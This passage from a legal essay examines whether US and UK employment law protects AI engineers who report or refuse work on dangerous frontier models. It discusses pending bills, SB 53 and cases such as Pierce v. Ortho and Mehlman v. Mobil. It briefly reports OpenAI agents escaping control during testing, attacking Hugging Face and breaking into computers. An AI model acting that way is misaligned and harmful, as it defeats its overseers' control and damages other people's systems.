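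In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending in early November. In early December, lawmakers were still arguing about what to attach to the defence bill, and it was unclear whether the whistleblower amendment would survive.

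If it doesn't, Grassley and his allies will have to start again, because unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That need not hurt a bill with sponsors from both parties, but the bill has to compete with many other AI proposals.

### House proposals and state law

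Proposals in the House of Representatives could give employees new federal protection while removing some of what they have in California. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Sayidali and colleagues report that the draft includes whistleblower protections, which they consider an improvement, but a smaller one than Grassley's bill.

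The draft would also override state laws on developing frontier models. It would leave in place state laws of "general applicability" and rules on models already deployed, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, would require companies to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois "would be federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

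A company could argue that Congress had preempted section 1107.1 along with the rest of SB 53, because the section applies only to frontier developers. Section 1102.5 applies to every employer in California, so it should survive as a law of general applicability. The covered employee in Case B would then lose her clearest protection under California law for reporting a danger that breaks no law, unless Congress replaced it. Other employees could still report illegal conduct under section 1102.5, but they would have to rely on breaches of the new federal duties instead of the old state ones.

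The threat to SB 53 has receded somewhat since the election. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only less strict state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte. Under that version, California could probably keep section 1107.1 if the federal law protected employees less. The rewritten bill would also make companies disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. If that became law, an engineer who fears this process could report that her company had concealed it or skipped an audit, even if she did not know how the resulting model might hurt anyone.

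## Refusing to take part in harmful or unlawful activity

Some American laws protect employees who refuse to take part in harmful or unlawful activity, as well as those who report it. Unlike the right to stop dangerous work, these laws do not depend on who would be hurt or where, so an engineer in San Francisco can use them even if the people at risk are on another continent. But she usually has to show that the work would break a law, or at least conflict with a public policy that lawmakers have already adopted. That makes these laws much more useful in Case B, where tests show that a model can help with a biological weapon, than in Case A.

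### Four refusal clauses

Section 1102.5(c) of the California Labor Code, the simplest of these clauses, forbids employers to retaliate against an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would violate a statute, rule or regulation. Because the clause does not mention danger, it protects an engineer who refuses to falsify a document even if doing so would hurt nobody, but it gives her no right to refuse lawful work that could kill thousands.

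The clause is also stricter than the one on reporting. An employee who reports a violation needs only reasonable cause to believe in it, but section 1102.5(c), which covers refusals, has no such wording. A California appeals court held in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019) that an employee who refuses must show that the activity would actually have broken the law. The stricter rule makes some sense, because a mistaken refusal leaves the company's work undone, while a mistaken report only leads to an investigation. But it forces an engineer to risk her job on a legal question she isn't trained to answer. If she is unsure, she should report her suspicion before she refuses anything.

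New York's section 740(2)(c) protects an employee who objects to, or refuses to participate in, "any such activity", meaning any activity that she may report. She can therefore apparently refuse even lawful work if she reasonably believes that it poses a substantial and specific danger to the public, although courts have had little time to confirm this.

New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act of 1986 (CEPA) also protects both employees who object to an activity and those who refuse to take part in it. The employee must reasonably believe that the activity is illegal, fraudulent or criminal, or that it is incompatible with a "clear mandate of public policy" on public health, safety or welfare or on protecting the environment.

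The fourth clause, in section 5851 of title 42 of the United States Code, applies to the nuclear industry. It protects an employee who refuses to engage in a practice that the federal nuclear statutes make unlawful, if she has told her employer what she thinks is illegal about it.

| Law | Does the work have to be illegal? | What must she show? |
|---|---|---|
| California, Labor Code § 1102.5(c) | Yes | The work would actually break a law |
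| New York, Labor Law § 740(2)(c) | No | She reasonably believed that it was illegal or posed a substantial and specific danger |
| New Jersey, CEPA | No | She reasonably believed that it was illegal or conflicted with a clear public policy, and the law or policy exists |
| Nuclear industry, 42 USC 5851 | Yes | A nuclear statute forbids the practice, and she identified the problem to her employer |

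People who worry about AI often compare it to nuclear power. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports that David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety official who resigned, warned in October 2026 that the risks are much larger than those of a single power station melting down. Even a nuclear engineer has no right under section 5851 to refuse work merely because it is dangerous. The clause helps her because regulators have made many dangerous practices illegal through licences and detailed technical rules. If Congress copied it into a statute on AI without writing similar rules, it would protect very few refusals.

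### The public-policy claim in California

An employee can also bring a public-policy claim, a lawsuit alleging that her dismissal violated a fundamental policy found in the law. Judges developed this exception to at-will employment largely in cases where employees had refused to do something. In *Petermann* (1959), a California case, a union had fired an employee who would not lie to a legislative committee. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), an employee said the oil company had fired him for refusing to join an illegal scheme to fix retail prices. The Supreme Court of California held that such an employee can sue in tort, meaning for a civil wrong rather than only for breach of contract.

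The court later limited which policies count. The policy must come from a constitution, a statute or a regulation that carries out a statute. It must benefit the public, not just the employee or her employer, and it must have been well established and fundamental when the company dismissed her. Judges may not supply a policy merely because they think it wise.

Richard Green, the plaintiff in *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), inspected parts for a company that supplied aircraft manufacturers. He complained to his managers that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection, and later lost his job. The court let his claim proceed because federal regulations on aircraft parts served a statutory policy of protecting the public from unsafe planes.

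Nobody could have known which plane might crash, when, or who would be aboard. So a public-policy claim can cover a danger with no identified victim, place or date, as long as a rule exists to prevent that danger. Green had complained rather than refused, but an inspector who refused to approve the parts could have cited the same policy. The engineer in Case A has to find rules for AI that are equivalent to those aviation rules.

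### Pierce v. Ortho

The closest precedent for her situation is the New Jersey Supreme Court's decision in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980). In 1975 Grace Pierce was a research director at Ortho and the only physician on a team developing loperamide, a liquid medicine for diarrhoea in infants, children and the elderly. The proposed formula contained saccharin, a sweetener whose safety scientists disputed. According to the court, the team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. But in March, apparently after a directive from the marketing division, everyone except Pierce decided to continue with the proposed formula.

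Pierce told her supervisor, Samuel Pasquale, that continuing would violate her interpretation of the Hippocratic oath. He took her off the project and asked her to choose another. Her salary would have stayed the same, but at a meeting in June she gathered that her managers thought she could not be promoted. She resigned the next day. The court assumed in her favour that Ortho had in effect dismissed her over the drug.

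The court used Pierce's case to recognise public-policy claims in New Jersey, holding that an employer may not dismiss someone for refusing an act that would violate a clear mandate of public policy. The employee must identify that mandate, which can come from legislation, regulations, court decisions and sometimes a professional code of ethics. The court ruled against Pierce because she had not identified one.

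Scientific disagreement counted heavily against Pierce. She testified that she did not know whether the formula was unsafe, only that saccharin was controversial, and she accepted that Pasquale was entitled to his opinion. Her lawyer did not intend to offer expert evidence that the formula was dangerous. The trial judge saw "a conflict in a medical viewpoint", according to the appeals court's opinion in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corporation*, which reversed his decision. The Supreme Court then agreed with the trial judge and found no public policy against research on drugs that are controversial but may benefit mankind.

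An engineer could avoid some of Pierce's mistakes by bringing experts and arguing that the model is dangerous, not just that people disagree about it. But without a clear mandate, better evidence would not be enough for her, just as it would not have been enough for Pierce.

The court also relied on the fact that the government had not yet approved testing the drug on people. Ortho first had to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which would then have had 30 days to object. In the court's view, Pierce "could not have harmed anyone by continuing to work on loperamide". The justices said that unethical conduct need not be imminent for an employee to refuse it. They added that the case would have been "far different" if the FDA had rejected the drug and Ortho had insisted on testing it anyway.

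This part of the reasoning fits AI badly. No American agency has to approve a frontier model before its developer trains or releases it, so an engineer cannot assume that somebody else will catch a mistake later. The research stage can also cause harm. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on experimental models that the company had not released. The engineer in Case A therefore has a good answer to the argument that her work cannot hurt anyone yet, but she still needs a source of public policy.

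Pierce's ethical argument failed because the court found the Hippocratic oath too general. It distinguished an employee's "personal morals" from the recognised code of her profession, and held that the oath's promise to do no harm did not specifically prohibit research short of human testing. Justice Pashman dissented because he thought she deserved a trial. He listed four sets of rules on medical experiments that were more detailed than the oath, including the Nuremberg Code, which calls for protecting the people in an experiment against "even remote possibilities of injury, disability, or death". The majority replied that Pierce had not relied on them.

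AI engineers have no equivalent of the Nuremberg Code. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, has a code of ethics that calls for extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning. But membership is voluntary, and a court would probably find that wording as general as the Hippocratic oath. Religious and philosophical objections raise separate questions, but under *Pierce* an employee who refuses work out of sincere conscience must still identify a public policy that supports the refusal.

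The court said that Pierce remained free to refuse work she considered unethical. It also left Ortho free to dismiss her for it.

### Mehlman v. Mobil

Myron Mehlman, Mobil's director of toxicology, had a clearer standard to rely on. In September 1989 he gave a talk in Tokyo to managers of Mobil's Japanese subsidiary about the health hazards of gasoline. By his account, one of them mentioned that the company's regular gasoline contained 5.7% or 5.8% benzene, which can cause leukaemia, and that modernising the refinery would cost several hundred million dollars. Mehlman told them, "You reduce it or do not sell it". Mobil removed him from his laboratory when he returned and dismissed him within weeks. It said he had misused company resources to help his wife's publishing business, and that the executives involved had not known about his remarks.

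The jury believed Mehlman and awarded him about $6.9 million, roughly half of it in punitive damages. The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the verdict under CEPA by four votes to two in *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (1998). Justice Pollock, who wrote the *Pierce* opinion, joined the majority.

Mobil argued that CEPA should apply only if the conduct threatened people in New Jersey. The court refused to impose "artificial geographical limits" and held that an employee who objects to a danger to foreigners has the same protection. Mehlman could not say who would become ill, when, or in which Japanese city, only that he would expect "many thousands to be injured". In these respects the danger was as diffuse as the one in Case B.

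But Mehlman knew how benzene harms people, and he could cite a specific limit. The Japanese Petroleum Association, an industry body, had adopted a guideline limiting benzene in gasoline to less than 5%. The guideline was voluntary, but a Mobil witness testified that his superior was responsible for complying with it, and Mobil's lawyer told the trial judge that no member would violate it. The court concluded that the guideline worked like a government regulation in practice. Together with a Japanese rule on benzene in drinking water and scientific evidence that Mobil did not contradict, it amounted to a clear mandate. The two dissenters were not satisfied that such a mandate existed in 1989 and wanted a new trial.

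The court also held that Mehlman did not need to have the guideline in mind when he objected, because CEPA's purpose is not "to make lawyers out of conscientious employees". He needed an objectively reasonable belief that the activity was illegal, fraudulent or harmful to the public, and that there was a "substantial likelihood" that it conflicted with a recognised source of public policy. Because this likelihood concerns the conflict with policy, a claim over a 2% chance of disaster would not automatically fail if a policy clearly forbade taking that chance.

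Mehlman objected to a practice rather than refusing an assignment, but CEPA treats the two alike. It does not cover every form of protest. In *Haworth v. Deborah Heart and Lung Center*, which the court mentioned, a blood-bank supervisor lost his CEPA claim because he had destroyed blood samples, allegedly to protest his hospital's poor system for identifying them. An engineer who declined to train a model would have a much better claim than one who deleted it.

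### SB 53 as a source of public policy

In California, SB 53 is the obvious statute for an engineer to cite. A court could easily accept that preventing catastrophes is a fundamental concern, but deciding what policy the statute contains is harder.

Most of SB 53's duties concern planning, honesty and reporting, and it does not forbid a developer from training a model on the ground that the model might prove catastrophic. Legislators did state in the bill's opening findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The engineer in Case A could argue that this is a policy against reckless development. But the findings create no duty, and they include praise for AI's benefits.

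An AI company could therefore borrow an argument from *Pierce*, where the court inferred from the drug laws that research may go ahead under the FDA's supervision. The company could say that SB 53 likewise allows development if the developer publishes its plans and follows them. The comparison is imperfect, because the FDA could have stopped Ortho's trial. As LawAI points out, California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of AI incidents, has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour. A judge would more likely conclude that the legislature had considered stronger rules and decided against them, though she might instead see the weak supervision as a reason to protect employees who refuse.

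SB 53 is more useful to an engineer who refuses a narrower task. If her manager asks her to write a public risk report she knows is materially false, the report would break the law, and section 1102.5(c) protects her refusal. The same is true in Case B if the company's published safety framework promises safeguards that the release would leave out.

Her claim in Case B would be fragile, however, because the company writes the framework. SB 53 lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Managers could lower the standard and order her to prepare the release a few days later. Unless the change made a public statement misleading, she would then be refusing lawful work, even though the model was as dangerous as before.

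### The suits to stop AI development

A court could also decide that existing law forbids the work. On November 12, 2026, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They filed their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) under section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.

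The plaintiffs argue that the companies are violating three California policies: promoting the safe development of frontier AI, preventing businesses from creating a public nuisance, and protecting computers from unauthorised access. According to Athrappully (2026) in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, the plaintiffs want an immediate injunction against developing or deploying any system more capable than a company's best current model.

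If they won that injunction, it would reverse the result in Case A. The engineer's manager would be telling her to do what the court had forbidden. Wilful disobedience of a court order is a crime in California, so section 1102.5(c) would protect her refusal. She would not have to defend her 2% estimate or explain how the model might kill anyone. The release in Case B would also be unlawful if the finished model was more capable than the injunction's benchmark model.

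An engineer who refused before the ruling would be less certain of protection. Section 1102.5(c) would protect her only if the work would actually have broken the law, so a final judgment that training stronger models was already an unfair practice could vindicate her years later. A preliminary injunction would help her less, since a judge can grant one without finally deciding whether the law was broken. A California trial court's ruling does not bind other judges, so engineers at companies outside the suit would benefit only indirectly, and not much unless an appeals court published an opinion.

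The plaintiffs face serious obstacles. Private parties can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups claim they had to divert resources from other work to address the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so they may well meet this requirement. A judge may still be reluctant to freeze a whole industry's research under a general law on business practices, particularly when the legislature has just passed a statute on the subject and chose not to impose a freeze.

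According to Common Dreams, the plaintiffs' lawyer Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, has said that it is "patently illegal" to develop and release products that a company knows are unsafe "in any respect". That is too broad, because companies lawfully sell motorcycles and kitchen knives knowing that they injure people. His claim that the companies are causing a public nuisance is more plausible, especially where their models have already broken into other people's computers.

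California's own suit against OpenAI, filed four days later, focuses on those incidents. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and experimenting with its models, and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major lab has identified.

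The state's suit would help fewer employees than the nonprofits' suit, but it is more likely to succeed because it challenges particular practices and doesn't depend on a private plaintiff's losses. If the state wins, an engineer could refuse to run a dangerous model in a test environment that she knows has leaked before, though she could not use the ruling to refuse all work on stronger models. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, no court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance.

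Courts may never decide whether the work an employee refused was unlawful. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. An OpenAI spokesman then said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. If the companies pause or settle, an engineer who has already lost her job for refusing may get the result she wanted without any ruling that the work was unlawful.

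### The same engineer in New York and New Jersey

Several AI companies based in San Francisco also employ people on the East Coast, and employees can generally rely on the law of the state where they work. Suppose the release in Case B breaks no law and is consistent with the company's framework.

| Where she works | Case A: refusing to train a stronger model | Case B: refusing to prepare the lawful release |
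|---|---|---|
| California | Loses, unless a court finds the training unlawful | Probably loses |
| New York | Probably loses, because the danger is not specific | Probably wins |
| New Jersey | Probably loses, because no clear policy forbids the training | Could win if she finds a clear standard |

In New York, she can refuse in Case B because her test results point to a specific danger. But section 740 is nearly her only protection, because New York's highest court declined to recognise public-policy claims in *Murphy v. American Home Products* (1983).

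In New Jersey, *Mehlman* lets her draw on an unusually wide range of sources. If the company sells the model in Europe, she could cite the EU AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risks, much as Mehlman cited Japanese standards for gasoline sold in Japan. She could also cite the commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

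The Seoul commitments resemble the Japanese guideline because an industry adopted them voluntarily to address a danger it acknowledged. But the guideline set the same limit for every refinery, whereas each AI company sets its own thresholds. The evidence in *Mehlman* also showed that oil companies felt bound by the guideline. A New Jersey engineer would have her best chance in Case B if several leading companies had independently adopted a rule that the release would break, such as never giving the public expert help with biological weapons. In Case A, she would have to show, before anyone had built the new model, that it would cross a threshold.

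In New Jersey, having safety as her job would not count against an employee. According to the law firm Seyfarth, an appeals court there once required such "watchdog" employees to show that they had either exhausted every internal channel or refused to take part. The state's Supreme Court removed that extra requirement in 2015.

### Whether one employee's forecast should count

Employers object that a single employee's prediction should not decide what a company builds. The majority in *Pierce* agreed, warning of "chaos" if one doctor's conscience could determine whether a research project continued. It added that an employee who follows her conscience should recognise that her colleagues and employer "might heed a different call".

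This argument equates refusing to work on a project with stopping it. Ortho took Pierce off the team, and she sued over the loss of her job. A refusal clause bars the company from punishing the employee but lets it give the work to someone else, so one refusal may disrupt a large laboratory very little.

The objection is stronger when many people refuse, or when the company hired the employee to do the work she now refuses. If 20 of the 40 engineers who can train a model refuse to do so and the company may not replace them, their forecasts would influence what it builds, and it would be paying 20 people who are not doing their jobs.

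The engineer and her employer may largely agree about the forecast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%, a figure the nonprofits cite in their complaint, although it covers more than mass death. The engineer and her employer may instead disagree about whether the risk is worth taking, and expertise in machine learning does not qualify either of them to decide that for everyone else.

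This is a good argument for requiring a clear mandate, because legislators at least answer to the public. But they often act late. Japan prohibited the sale of gasoline with 5% or more benzene in 1991, two years after Mehlman objected to it. If the oil industry had not adopted its guideline earlier, he might have lost despite being right. George Geary, a salesman at United States Steel, lost his case in Pennsylvania's highest court in 1974 after warning that a new product was dangerous. The court ruled against him partly because he was not qualified to make technical judgements, although by his account the company had withdrawn the product after his warning.

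Later research has given less support to Pierce's fears. In 2000 the US government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens, after scientists concluded that the way it caused tumours in rats did not apply to people. Her caution was reasonable in 1975, but a law that let every such objection stop a project would have delayed a useful medicine for little benefit. Three cases are too few to show how often objectors are right.

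New York's test is a sensible compromise for Case B. The employee's forecast counts only if it is reasonable and concerns a specific danger, so a judge can examine the evidence without deciding whether AI in general is worth the risk. But the evidence for some catastrophes may become specific only when it is too late to prevent them. A legislature that wanted to help the engineer in Case A could require the company to offer her other work, as Ortho did with Pierce, or severance pay if it had none. She could then refuse on grounds of conscience without losing her income, and the company would still decide what to build.

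## Refusing on grounds of conscience

Grace Pierce lost her case against Ortho because she could not name a public policy that supported her objection. Other laws protect an employee's religion or conscience even without such a policy. Under these laws, judges look at what the employee believes rather than how likely the harm is or whom it would reach, so a diffuse risk does not in itself rule out protection. In 1989, Germany's highest labour court took seriously the objection of doctors who refused to research an anti-nausea drug because armies might use it in a nuclear war.

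An AI engineer's main difficulty is that her fear usually rests on evidence and argument, and American courts often treat such a fear as an opinion about facts, which laws on religion do not protect. British tribunals make a similar distinction, but theirs is more favorable to her. Even if her belief qualifies, an employer with no other suitable work for her may be able to dismiss her.

### What counts as religion under Title VII

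Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating because of religion. It also requires them to accommodate an employee's religion by adjusting her job so that she can follow her beliefs, unless this would cause the business undue hardship.

An employee's beliefs can count as religious under Title VII even if she doesn't believe in God. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, includes moral or ethical beliefs about right and wrong that are "sincerely held with the strength of traditional religious views". No religious group needs to share the belief, according to section 1605.1 of the EEOC's regulations (eCFR, *“Religious” nature of a practice or belief*).

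The Commission took this standard from two Supreme Court cases about men who refused military service. In the second, *Welsh v. United States* (1970), Elliott Welsh had struck the reference to religious training from his application for an exemption. He won anyway, because he opposed killing as strongly as a religious pacifist would. But the lead opinion excluded people whose objection rests solely on "considerations of policy, pragmatism, or expediency". An atheist engineer who thinks it deeply wrong to risk other people's lives might therefore qualify, while a colleague who only thinks the next training run is unwise would not.

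The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit applied the standard strictly in *Fallon v. Mercy Catholic Medical Center* (2017). A hospital had fired Fallon for refusing a flu vaccine that he thought might do more harm than good. According to Justia, the trial court dismissed his claim because his beliefs, though sincere and strongly held, were not religious, and the appeals court agreed. Courthouse News reported that Judge Jane Roth called his worry "a medical belief, not a religious one". He had combined it with a moral rule, roughly that one should not harm one's own body, but in her view one isolated rule was not a comprehensive system of beliefs about ultimate questions.

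The engineer in Case A reasons in much the same way. She estimates a 2% chance of catastrophe and has a rule against helping to kill people. Her rule is more important than Fallon's, and hardly anyone would disagree with it, but she is still applying a single rule to a disputed forecast.

### Detwiler and the source of the objection

The Ninth Circuit's *Detwiler v. Mid-Columbia Medical Center* (2025) matters most in California because that court's rulings bind the federal trial courts there. Sherry Detwiler managed health records and data privacy at an Oregon hospital. The hospital excused her from Covid vaccination on religious grounds but required a weekly nasal test. She had read that the swabs contained traces of ethylene oxide, which can cause cancer. She believed her body was a temple of the Holy Spirit and that she had a religious duty not to harm it, and she said prayer had confirmed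 her decision to refuse the test. She offered to take saliva tests or work from home. The hospital refused both and dismissed her in December 2021.

Two of the three judges ruled against her. They accepted that her belief about her body was religious, but not her belief about the swab, which came from her own reading of medical research. Without that reading she would have had no reason to refuse the test, so "her secular judgment" was "the sole basis of her objection". An employee must show a sufficient connection between her religion and the specific belief that conflicts with her work. The judges worried that without this requirement, anyone could turn a preference into a religious duty. They imagined an employee who exercises daily because her body is a temple, reads that mornings are best for exercise, and demands to miss early meetings.

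Judge VanDyke objected in dissent that almost every religiously motivated act combines a general principle with some view of the facts. He has a point. A Muslim who refuses to handle pork relies on a label to know what is in a sausage, and nobody would call his refusal secular for that reason. His case differs from the employee's mainly in that nobody disputes the label. If the result depends on whether the judge finds the employee's factual claims credible, as VanDyke feared, then judges are assessing how reasonable a religious objection is, which they are not supposed to do.

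In April 2026 the full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear *Detwiler v. Mid-Columbia Medical Center* (2026), with eight judges dissenting. In one of the two dissents, Judge Forrest argued that courts may ask only whether an employee sincerely holds a belief and regards it as religious. In August, the Ninth Circuit (2026) relied on *Detwiler* to hold that an employee named Ledezma had not raised a religious objection to a vaccine requirement at the health company Optum.

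*Detwiler* seriously weakens the case of the engineer in Case A, even if she is devout. If she says that God forbids her to help kill people and that this model might kill millions, a judge would accept the first belief as religious but attribute the second to her reading of AI research. She would have no reason to refuse the work without the second belief.

Better evidence would not help her and might hurt. The test results in Case B make her fear far more credible, but they also make it look more like an engineer's professional judgment.

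### Objections that need no forecast

Religious employees have done better when they objected to the nature of a thing rather than its possible effects. In the Third Circuit's *McDowell v. Bayhealth Medical Center, Inc.* (2024), eight former employees of a Delaware hospital company lost after arguing that their bodies were God's temples and that the Covid vaccine was unsafe. But the trial judge had let other Bayhealth employees proceed with similar claims based on their opposition to abortion. They believed that life begins at conception and that the vaccine's developers had used fetal tissue. Their objection also relied on a factual claim, but it was tied to a specific religious teaching and would have been the same if the vaccine were safe.

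Some employees may object to AI work on religious grounds. A Quaker engineer might refuse to adapt a model for choosing military targets because her faith forbids her to take part in war. Another engineer might believe that only God should create minds greater than our own, and refuse to train any model that could become one. Neither would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and a court could not reject the second engineer's belief just because most computer scientists find it strange.

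This result is perverse if the aim is to prevent disasters, because an engineer who has studied the danger for years probably has no protection, while a colleague who considers the model harmless but blasphemous has a plausible claim. Title VII makes more sense as a law against forcing people to choose between their religion and their job. It was never meant to protect employees according to how well they predict harm.

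A secular engineer can try to use the EEOC's wording on moral beliefs. She would argue that nobody may impose even a small chance of extinction on people who have not agreed to it. Some people organise their lives around this moral principle. They choose their careers, give away part of their income and decide whether to have children partly because of what they think humanity's future requires. These choices are the best evidence that the belief has the strength of a religious one. Under *Fallon*, however, she would also have to show that the belief is part of a comprehensive view of life. The 2% estimate would remain a weak point because without it the principle does not forbid anything she does at work.

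California's employment discrimination statute is unlikely to protect an employee whose objection to AI work is secular. In *Friedman v. Southern California Permanente Medical Group* (2002), a vegan lost a job offer after refusing a mumps vaccine grown in chicken embryos. A state appeals court accepted that he lived by his beliefs but held that his veganism was a secular philosophy, not a "religious creed" under the statute.

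Several other federal appeals courts are more lenient than the Ninth Circuit, including the Seventh, which covers Chicago. In August 2026, Detwiler asked the Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement, according to Mealey's *Fired Administrator Asks High Court To Resolve Religious Bias COVID Testing Dispute* (2026). If Detwiler wins, a religious engineer in California could probably get past the first stage of a lawsuit by plausibly connecting her refusal to her faith, though a secular engineer would gain less.

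Whatever legal standard applies, an employee should explain her objection in writing when she makes it. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit revived the claim of an Oregon nurse whose hospital had put her on unpaid leave. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Reinstates Vax Objector's Religious Bias Case*, the trial court had overlooked a letter explaining why she wanted a vaccine exemption.

### The man who would not make tank turrets

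The U.S. Supreme Court was much more generous to an objector in *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981). Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, made sheet steel at an Indiana foundry. When the company closed his department, it moved him to one that made tank turrets. He looked for a transfer and found that every remaining department produced weapons directly. He asked to be laid off, the company refused, and he quit in November 1975.

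Indiana denied him unemployment benefits. The state's supreme court thought he had made a "personal philosophical choice" and found his position inconsistent because he refused to make turrets but said he was willing to work for a steel company whose products might end up in a tank. A friend at the plant, also a Jehovah's Witness, saw nothing unscriptural in the work.

Eight of the nine justices sided with Thomas. They held that courts should not pick apart a religious belief because the believer is struggling with it or cannot explain it precisely, and that believers of the same faith may disagree. Thomas had drawn a line between steel and turrets, and the justices said it was "not for us to say" that the line was unreasonable.

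Under this reasoning, several facts that an AI company might raise against a religious engineer who refuses to train its next model would not show that her belief is insincere or not religious. She may have trained last year's model without complaint, she may be willing to maintain the computers that will run the training, and her closest friend on the team may share her faith and see no problem. Thomas's part in a future war was also small and remote, but he objected to taking part at all, and he did not have to say which tank would kill anyone, or when.

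Nobody doubted that Thomas was making parts for tanks, whereas the employer of the engineer in Case A would deny that she is helping to build something that could kill everyone. The justices also confined their ruling to beliefs rooted in religion, so it does not help people whose refusal is a personal philosophical choice.

Thomas won unemployment benefits but did not get his job back. He brought his claim against the state under the First Amendment, which does not bind private employers. An engineer who resigned for religious reasons could use the case to claim a few hundred dollars a week, a small fraction of her salary. If she wants to stay, she has to rely on her employer's duty to accommodate her religion.

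### Accommodation after Groff

Until 2023, American employers could refuse religious accommodations fairly easily. Lower courts had interpreted a 1977 Supreme Court case as allowing a refusal if the accommodation would cost the employer more than a trifling amount. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), a case brought by Gerald Groff, a Christian postal worker who resigned after the Postal Service disciplined him for refusing to deliver parcels on Sundays.

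An employer must now show that an accommodation would bring "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business", the American Bar Association reports. According to JD Supra, the burden must be substantial in the overall context of the business. The justices did not decide whether Groff should have had his Sundays off.

If an engineer has a qualifying belief, this test should help her more at a large AI company than at a small one. A company with thousands of staff and billions of dollars to spend on computing would find it hard to argue that moving one engineer from training to security testing is a substantial cost. A start-up that needs all five of its engineers for its only model could easily make that argument. The large company would have a better case if she refused every task that contributed to stronger models, because it would be paying her to do very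 little of the job it hired her for.

It also doesn't matter under Title VII that someone else will do the work, though it might under Britain's section 100(1)(e). A Title VII accommodation protects the employee from taking part in something she believes is wrong, so a company that excuses her and trains the model on schedule without her has met its legal obligation.

Employers have still won some recent cases. *Ninth Circuit Rules in Favor of Employers in Two Recent Religious Discrimination* (Tang, Suzor and Smith) pairs *Detwiler*, which concerns what the employee must show, with a 2025 decision about a Washington State fire department, which concerns what the employer must show. About a quarter of the department's firefighters had asked for exemptions from vaccination, and the court held that keeping them all at work would have been an undue hardship. The firefighters then asked the Supreme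 Court to clarify whether an employer must prove an actual hardship, but the justices declined in October 2026, according to *High Court Won't Revisit Groff Religious Accommodation Test* (Gurrieri, 2026).

A hospital also won a case in 2026 over its dismissal of an unvaccinated nurse who cared for newborns and patients with weak immune systems. National Law Review's *Hospital Established Undue Hardship In Denying Nurse’s Religious Exemption From Vaccine Mandate* reports that the Ninth Circuit relied on health and safety burdens as well as operational and financial ones. An engineer who declines to train a model puts no patient at risk, so her employer would have to argue mainly from financial loss and delay. But if a quarter of the people who can train the model refuse together, the company could make much the same argument as the fire department.

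### Belief in a coming catastrophe in Britain

British law explicitly protects secular beliefs. The Equality Act 2010 forbids employers to discriminate because of religion or "any religious or philosophical belief", and the leading case on philosophical belief concerned a belief about a global catastrophe.

Tim Nicholson was head of sustainability at Grainger, a large property company, until it made him redundant in 2008. He claimed that the real reason was his belief in man-made climate change and the moral duty to act on it. He had stopped flying, renovated his house to save energy and cut down on meat, and he said he feared for the future of the human race.

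In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that such a belief could qualify for protection. Mr Justice Burton set out five criteria:

1. The employee genuinely holds the belief.
2. It is a belief and not an opinion or viewpoint based on the present state of information available.
3. It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
4. It has a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance.
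5. It is worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity and does not conflict with the fundamental rights of others.

The case settled before a tribunal decided why Grainger had chosen Nicholson for redundancy.

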